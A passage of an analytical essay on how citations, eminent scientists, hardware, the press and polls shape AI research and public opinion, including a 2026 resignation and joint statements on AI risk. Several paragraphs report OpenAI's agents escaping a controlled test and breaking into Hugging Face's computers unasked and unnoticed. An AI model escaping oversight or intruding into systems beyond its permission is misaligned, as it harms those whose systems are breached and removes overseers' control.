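This correction works only if the qualities that attract citations impress reviewers to the same degree. An impressive demonstration, free code or a fashionable subject could lead AK to share a paper and researchers to cite it later, without improving its review score. Weissburg and colleagues also cite two randomised trials from other fields, published in 2016 and 2023, which found no clear effect of social media promotion on citations. But the two AI accounts have many more followers than those in earlier studies,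 and AI researchers use X more, so promotion could still increase citations in AI.

AK could settle much of the question by listing 200 papers worth sharing and posting a random half of them. Komatsuzaki would have to take part, because AK had also shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki posted.

### When an eminent scientist dies

The best natural experiment on influence comes from outside AI. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died prematurely. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the researcher published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

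In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase at 8.6% on average across the areas of 452 scientists. An area that received 100 papers a year from outsiders would then receive about 109. The change is modest, and eminent scientists clearly do not keep everyone else out.

A premature death changes who is in a field without changing the evidence for anyone's theory. If outsiders had stayed away only because the dominant ideas were better, they would have had no reason to arrive just after a star scientist died. This makes the study much stronger evidence of influence than a comparison of popular and unpopular papers. How the influence worked is less clear. Outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge a famous person, or the death may have freed grants and journal space. In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers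 all impeded newcomers, and concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

The newcomers' high citation counts suggest that some of their work would have been valuable earlier, though citations partly measure attention. The result may also apply poorly to AI today, where a dominant approach depends less on any one person. If a well-known advocate of large language models died, the data centres and the companies' plans would remain.

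### AI agents as readers

Researchers now also use AI agents to search the literature, and an experimenter can give agents a false history, which would be hard to do with a real field. Chupilkin's fictitious selections made economics papers far more popular with later agents. He also ran a simpler comparison, in which 1,000 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol chose which of the 114 papers to read. Half of the copies could see how often earlier agents in their group had picked each paper.

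Agents who saw the counts chose an average of 14.3 papers each, and the others chose 17.3. Five groups with counts chose 73 different papers in total, and five groups without them chose 90. In a typical group with counts, about 13 papers received 80% of the selections, compared with about 23 in a group without. The overall rankings were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.95), so the counts mostly concentrated attention on papers that the agents already liked.

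Chupilkin assigned the false head starts at random, so differences in paper quality cannot explain their effect. He did not test whether the narrower reading lists led to worse research. He cites two other 2026 studies that also suggest narrowing. Hao and colleagues link scientists' use of AI to a narrower range of topics, and Tang and Yang examine how similar AI research agents' ideas are.

### Ideas that suit the machines

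A method can also win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery" and argues that it has delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures.

Suppose a new method needs half as many calculations as the standard one, but today's chips perform its kind of calculation at a twentieth of the speed, so it takes ten times as long to train. With a fixed budget, researchers will have to test a much smaller version, which will probably score worse than the standard method. The score will be accurate, but anyone who concludes that the idea is bad will have blamed it for a limitation of the chips. People could have made the same mistake about neural networks before they could train them on graphics chips.

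The lottery can also speed up research. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that concentrating on ideas that existing machines can run brings quick progress, as it did with neural networks on graphics chips. But manufacturers may then design chips for the winner, which makes every alternative more expensive to try. In the paper's example, chips built for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could hold back other ways of generating text.

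Researchers have some control over which hardware becomes available. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms and software for chips still in development, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build those chips. A large company can act on this advice more easily than a university group with an unpopular idea.

### The case for concentration

Concentrating on one approach is sensible if it keeps working, although most of these studies treat a narrow field as a problem. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods that can use more computation eventually do much better because computation keeps getting cheaper.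 His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

The record supports him on several points. Hidden Markov models beat the linguists' rules in DARPA's contests, and a network that learned its own visual features beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet. Researchers did not accept these results out of deference. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says that minds began to change only after striking results on a familiar benchmark. Without such benchmarks, he thinks, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. On his account, the test that Koch and Peterson blame for the monoculture first helped an unpopular idea gain acceptance.

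Koch and Peterson concede much of this. They say AI made its most dramatic progress after funders and companies began to set its goals, and that this seriously challenges the belief that science needs undirected research. François Chollet told them that the field had been getting diminishing returns from scale for years, and that a training run costing billions might make a model only 20% better. Since then, the best score on his ARC-AGI-3 games has risen steeply within about six months, even in the Standard harness. This rise is evidence against a general slowdown, but it does not prove that scale was enough, because companies have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

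Sutton's argument supports methods that can use more computation, but it gives no basis for choosing among them. In 1988 the successful general method was the hidden Markov model, and if the whole field had worked only on that, nobody would have been working on neural networks. Neural networks survived because a small group kept developing them while other methods did better. Klinger and colleagues quote an article that describes back-propagation as having been "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything" for decades.

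### Efficient or premature?

Researchers can each choose sensibly and still leave their field too concentrated on one technology. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong reasons to work on the dominant technology even when society would benefit from more variety.

Suppose 100 teams work on the leading method, and n teams together produce 10√n units of progress, so each extra team adds less than the one before. The 100 teams produce 100 units and share the credit equally, so each gets credit for one unit. If ten leave, the other 90 still produce about 94.9 units, so the field loses only about 5.1. The ten that left work on an alternative that will probably fail but would be worth 180 units if it succeeded.

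The field gains from the move if the alternative has more than about a 2.9% chance of success, since 2.9% of 180 is a little over 5.1. But the ten teams would give up ten units of credit, so they will leave only if the chance is above 5.6%. Below 2.9%, concentration is efficient. Between 2.9% and 5.6%, it is premature, even though every team is acting reasonably. Above 5.6%, the teams will leave without encouragement, unless they underestimate the chance because everyone around them does.

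Nobody knows these probabilities for real alternatives to deep learning, and current scores are poor evidence of them. Suppose the leading method makes errors on 10% of questions, and ten times as much computation reduces this to 9%. A rival method makes errors on 20%, but the same increase halves its errors. After one such increase, the rival still makes slightly more errors than the leading method (10% against 9%), but after two it makes far fewer (5% against 8.1%). Researchers who want to know whether they dropped a method too early therefore need to measure how quickly it improves with more resources, after giving it careful engineering and suitable chips. If neglected methods level off under these conditions, researchers were right to drop them.

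Funders could also copy what made Azoulay and colleagues' study useful, a change in opportunity unrelated to merit. They could screen unconventional proposals for basic competence, then choose by lottery which ones receive a large amount of computing time. Klinger and colleagues point out that funders find it hard to tell a promising neglected idea from one that researchers neglect for good reason, and a lottery would not require them to. After five or ten years, independent judges could compare the winners' results with what the same amount of money had produced in conventional projects that only just won funding. If the unconventional projects had produced more, research had concentrated too early. If nearly all of them had failed even with enough computing power, the researchers who had avoided those ideas were probably using good judgment, even if fashion also influenced their choice.

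## How expert readings reach the public

A researcher who doubts a popular explanation of an AI result can sometimes test it, but most citizens cannot and have to rely on experts. They learn what AI systems can do from companies, journalists, politicians and one another, and what they believe depends heavily on which experts they hear. Their opinions matter because they vote, choose careers and decide which products to use.

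### From a laboratory to a headline

People select what to pass on at every stage between a laboratory and a newspaper reader. Researchers discuss what their result means, usually inside a company, and the company decides what to publish and who may speak. Its communications staff write an announcement built around one interpretation and often brief journalists before the release. Journalists then have perhaps a few hours to find someone with relevant credentials who answers quickly and speaks clearly. Editors tend to take the headline from the strongest sentence. Readers share the stories that alarm or please them, politicians respond to what many people have shared, and journalists report on that response.

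An expert who answers "it depends on how they ran the test" can be passed over at each stage for one who expects AI to cure cancer or kill everyone, even if nobody means to mislead. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3.4% of researchers gave existential risk as their greatest worry. Suppose that journalists are ten times as likely to quote one of these researchers as any other. Of 1,000 researchers, the 34 who gave this answer would then supply 26% of the quotations, and a reader who treated the quoted experts as a fair sample would think the answer almost eight times as common as it is. A preference for quoting optimists or sceptics would distort the reader's estimate in the same way.

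In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) counted the sources in 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned companies' products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The count is old and covers one country. It also doesn't show whether outlets preferred company sources or used them because companies were producing much of the news.

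### Experts are more optimistic than the public

Researchers and the public give very different answers in surveys about AI's benefits, so the public does not simply adopt the average expert's opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, while 57% of the British public said the same in a government survey. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, so the exact differences mean little, although British researchers gave much the same answers as the rest.

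In 2025, the Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States between 1,013 AI experts and the general public. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Both groups wanted more regulation.

Researchers and the British public agreed much more about harms. Both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, which people can judge from their own experience.

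These gaps do not show that the public is wrong. People who choose a career in AI probably already expected good things from it, and many profit from it. Ignorance also does not explain the public's fears very well. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar pattern from late 2024, when 49% of respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI had this concern, compared with 36% of all respondents.

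Many people have no firm opinion about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a comparison by Bao and colleagues that placed 45.9% of the public in an "ambiguous" group, against 28.8% of AI scientists. These people might be more easily influenced by experts than people with settled views are. The experts they see on television are a small and unusual selection.

### Headlines and consensus messages in experiments

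Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's potential for catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern in every case.

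The experiments tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction are a distraction. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London and a co-author of the survey of AI researchers, argues that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract from governing the technology people already have. Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes readers worry less about others. It does not address Stilgoe's main concern, how governments spend their time. A parliamentary committee with ten meetings a year can run out of time for current problems even if voters still worry about them.

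The headlines varied in content but not in speaker, so they cannot show how much an expert's name adds. The best measurements of this effect come from climate science. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Among 10,527 participants, the message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and worry by about 0.05.

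People therefore learned what experts thought much more readily than they changed their own minds. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations moves about two people in a hundred to the other side, and a shift of 0.10 moves about four. A poll of 1,000 people would probably not detect either shift. AI experts also agree much less than climate scientists do, so an honest message would describe a weaker consensus. Repeated messages from many sources could have a larger effect than a single message, but that is harder to test.

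### What a joint statement adds

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no new evidence about AI. The centre said the statement was partly meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took such risks seriously.

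Like the message read aloud to the ten doubting researchers, the statement made speaking up less risky. A worried researcher knew that her employer, her students and the press could see the names on it, so a critic could no longer dismiss her concern as one no serious scientist shared. A journalist could report the concern as the view of leading experts without having to judge the arguments.

The statement's brevity attracted many signatures but also limits what they prove. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign. The list is good evidence that prominent experts held the view, but it is poor evidence of how many experts did, because nobody recorded how many people declined to sign.

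British opinion moved sharply that year. YouGov (2023) had regularly asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016 only 5% chose robots or AI, but after the statement YouGov reported a sudden ten-point rise. ChatGPT had also appeared between the surveys, so the statement cannot account for the whole rise. In the United States, YouGov (2023) found in November that 43% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. A year later the figure was 36% in the survey that MarketingProfs reports. Chance would not normally produce a seven-point difference in samples of that size, though the two surveys may have differed in other ways. Concern seems to have faded somewhat since 2023, even though the statement and its signatures stayed online.

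The 2023 statement named a danger without a remedy, but the title of a second joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, named one. By mid-September, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that companies should pace AI development. An executive who wants to slow down but fears losing to rivals has a reason to say so once everyone knows the rivals face the same request. Public statements may also be safer than private talks. Kommersant's *Politico* points out that American law might treat an agreement among several laboratories to slow down as collusion between competitors.

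The dates are consistent with the letter having influenced executives, but a security breach in the same month would explain them equally well. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach would have given executives a reason to reconsider even if they had ignored the letter.

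### A resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. In his thread he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes the thread at length.

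Taken literally, that sentence is about what his colleagues believe, which he was well placed to know. Headlines such as The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) kept only the second half, turning a report about colleagues into a forecast about the world, on which a pretraining researcher has much less authority. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* reported more of his argument, including his claim that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private.

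Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that current models posed no such threat and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported both men's statements the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. That evening Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god," according to the British magazine Prospect.

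Viewers had now heard three experts, but the three opinions were not separate pieces of evidence about extinction. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, so he would almost certainly have supported the warning whatever Coxon's grounds were. Under Goldman's rule, an endorsement that would have come regardless adds no evidence. Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments.

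Hubinger's reply did add evidence for a narrower claim, Coxon's statement that people inside the laboratories were privately afraid. An outsider could have dismissed this as the complaint of someone leaving, but Hubinger was a senior colleague who was staying, and he confirmed it under his own name. That made the claim more believable, and everyone following the story knew that others had seen the confirmation. It still covered only part of the industry, and Coxon himself thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake.

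Prospect found the episode odd because a junior researcher had caused a political scramble by repeating familiar claims. Nick Bostrom had made the case in *Superintelligence* in 2014, Stephen Hawking had regularly warned of the danger, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the year before. Coxon's announcement still drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

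One reason may be that a resignation happens on a particular day and involves a person giving something up, which makes it easier to report as news than an argument in a book. Prospect suggested that the posts were a final straw for people already uneasy about AI. It also complained that journalists had hardly asked where the claims came from, because they assumed that a technology's makers know it best. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, likewise thought the coverage left readers without enough answers.

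### Had the summer supplied new evidence?

Coxon's arguments were old, but some of the evidence for them was new. He cited the Hugging Face attack and called such events "warning shots". Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents with their own models. In a discussion at The Argument before September, pollsters had suggested that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, as it did when the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. On this account, people paid attention for the good reason that events had made an old prediction more plausible.

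The incidents showed that AI agents could break into computers without anyone asking them to, and that the companies responsible did not notice at first. They did not establish the rest of the prediction, that a system could survive attempts to shut it down or that anything like it could kill everyone. Coxon told CNN that current models posed no extinction risk because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

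The attack came in July and Coxon resigned in September, so the timing of any shift in opinion can partly test which was responsible. A shift before September would point to the incidents, and a later one to Coxon. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so opinion may not have changed. A three-point increase would also be about as large as the climate experiments suggest an expert message can produce.

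Other measures changed little, or had changed earlier. On 30 September Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, when Quinnipiac University (2026) already found more concern than excitement about AI. Before the resignation, Gallup (2026) had reported that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

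Coxon's warning therefore changed what people talked about much more clearly than what they thought of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The polls cannot rule out a larger change in opinion about extinction, because their tracking questions covered only AI's general effects.

### How many people expect a catastrophe

Several polls did ask about human survival that autumn, and a reader could have taken very different headlines from them.

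| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September, United States | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September, United States | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October, United States | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
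| Russian Field, 3–6 November, Russia | Whether fears of losing control of AI are justified | 18% definitely, 41% probably |

The American results range from 33% to 73%, mainly because the questions differ, as they did in the surveys of researchers. Someone can be concerned about extinction without rating the risk as high. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that YouGov's older question about "concern" probably biased the answers too.

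Other questions are just as sensitive. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of Americans in the October poll called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. A few weeks earlier, Reuters/Ipsos had found that 39% were negative and 11% positive, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Of those who took a side in that poll, 78% were negative. Many unsure people apparently lean towards "good" when a pollster presses them to choose.

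The 17% who told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity rated this outcome far more likely than Hubinger, who put the chance at "more than 10%". Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives an average of 12% for this answer across six countries in the same study. Some respondents may have picked the most dramatic option without much thought. Others may have remembered that experts called the danger serious, but not how likely the experts said it was.

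Quinnipiac found that people were still more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in mid-September. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, more than twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. People responding to evidence would give more weight to hacking, since AI agents had already done it that summer. But the respondents might have given the same answers in June, because hacking was familiar long before AI agents did it.

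Politics seems to affect who believes a warning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern about AI ending humanity rose among American liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same incidents and could hear the same experts, so explaining the difference requires some account of whom each group trusts. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, which gave his supporters a reason to discount them. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in the week of 18–21 September. In the Politico poll, however, 17% of each camp expected near-certain destruction, so the division is not complete.

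LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of the warnings. People are poor judges of why they changed a habit, and a question that mentions the warnings can lead them to name the warnings as the cause. Records of how often the same people used AI before and after 8 September would be better evidence.

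The Russian poll reported in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) suggests that the concern lasted and extended beyond the West, though the poll has no earlier figure for comparison. Russians over 60 were the most likely to call the fears justified (68%), and those under 30 were the least likely (49%). In the United States, by contrast, adults under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society. Our World in Data warns that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare even for Americans.

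### The case that commercial interests decide

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks that debates like this one start from an assumption that benefits the industry. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" was a marketing device from the beginning. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would join several unrelated problems in one grant proposal and separate their work from cybernetics, a rival field. Companies still use the term for programs that fold proteins, play chess and write text. In her view, this makes separate products look like a single thing that can learn anything, and audiences add to that impression with ideas from science fiction.

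She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru applied this argument to the summer's news in *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review (Gebru and Bender, 2026). They contend that the hacking incidents were security failures and that the companies' mathematical results were less novel than they seemed. They object particularly to the phrase "rogue model" because it shifts the blame from a company to its product. On this view, even an apology can work as an advertisement, since customers learn from it how powerful the software is.

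In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Green, Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang define hype as speculative, industry-led stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgent. They argue that these stories do harm by concentrating money and power in the industry and leaving the public little say, whether or not they are false. Better technical education would therefore not help much. They recommend undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and organising for other uses of technology.

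Commercial interest helps to explain which reading starts to spread, while cascades and common knowledge explain only how it spreads after that. Companies own the models, decide who may test them and pay for the announcements. Brennen and colleagues' count of sources is consistent with this, as is Bender's complaint that journalists treat optimists and doomsayers from industry as authorities and put everyone else in a "sceptics box".

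It is harder to say what would count against the theory. Enthusiasm about AI plainly helps companies sell it, but the reading that attracted so much attention in September was that AI might kill everyone, and 48% of Americans in Politico's poll wanted a pause. Josh Marshall's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, in Talking Points Memo, shows how a slowdown could also be profitable. The leading companies could keep their advantage and earn money from ordinary products instead of paying for risky research just before selling shares to the public. However, Kommersant reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would put off its share sale beyond 2026 because of safety concerns, which does not fit Marshall's timetable. If speeding up, slowing down and delaying a sale can all serve the companies' interests, the theory is compatible with any outcome. Its supporters could make it testable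 by writing down beforehand which reading would help which company, then checking which one spread.

Poor security at Hugging Face would also not show that the agents were unremarkable, because a burglary requires both a weak lock and someone able to open it. Marshall agrees that experts describe AI in misleadingly human terms, and he tries to restate their accounts as what the programs did, without what they "wanted". He still concludes that agents often do things their makers neither predicted nor allowed.

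### Insiders, costs and audiences

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders cannot, because they see unreleased models and failed tests and hear what managers say in meetings. How much this matters depends on the claim. When Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, he was speaking about his own job, and few people could know better. His estimate of more than 10% depends on future technology, politics and luck, and nobody has inside information about those. Coxon was well placed to describe the mood among his colleagues, although he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

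If someone gives something up to issue a warning, that is some evidence that they mean it. Coxon told Axios that employees had to stay six months before receiving their shares, so by leaving early he gave up his stake in Anthropic and had nothing to gain from raising its value. That makes a marketing stunt unlikely. He also admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, which a propagandist would have left out. But sincere people can be wrong, and colleagues can all sincerely make the same mistake. Hubinger risked less than an employee elsewhere might have, because Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes such dangers seriously.

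Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, although 73% were concerned about a danger that some of those leaders had described. Many people evidently took the warning seriously without trusting the executives who repeated it. They may have found it more believable from someone who had just quit, or they may have distrusted the executives because they believed the warning.

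Critics of hype, like the companies they criticize, have audiences and interests. MIT Technology Review published Gebru and Bender's essay in two languages, and Prospect gave critics a long, sympathetic article even as it lamented that the press ignores them. A writer known for exposing hype would lose readers by admitting that a company's claim was sound. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green openly want to weaken the other side's standing. If they succeeded, a reading might disappear because its supporters had lost their authority, even if no one had shown it to be false.
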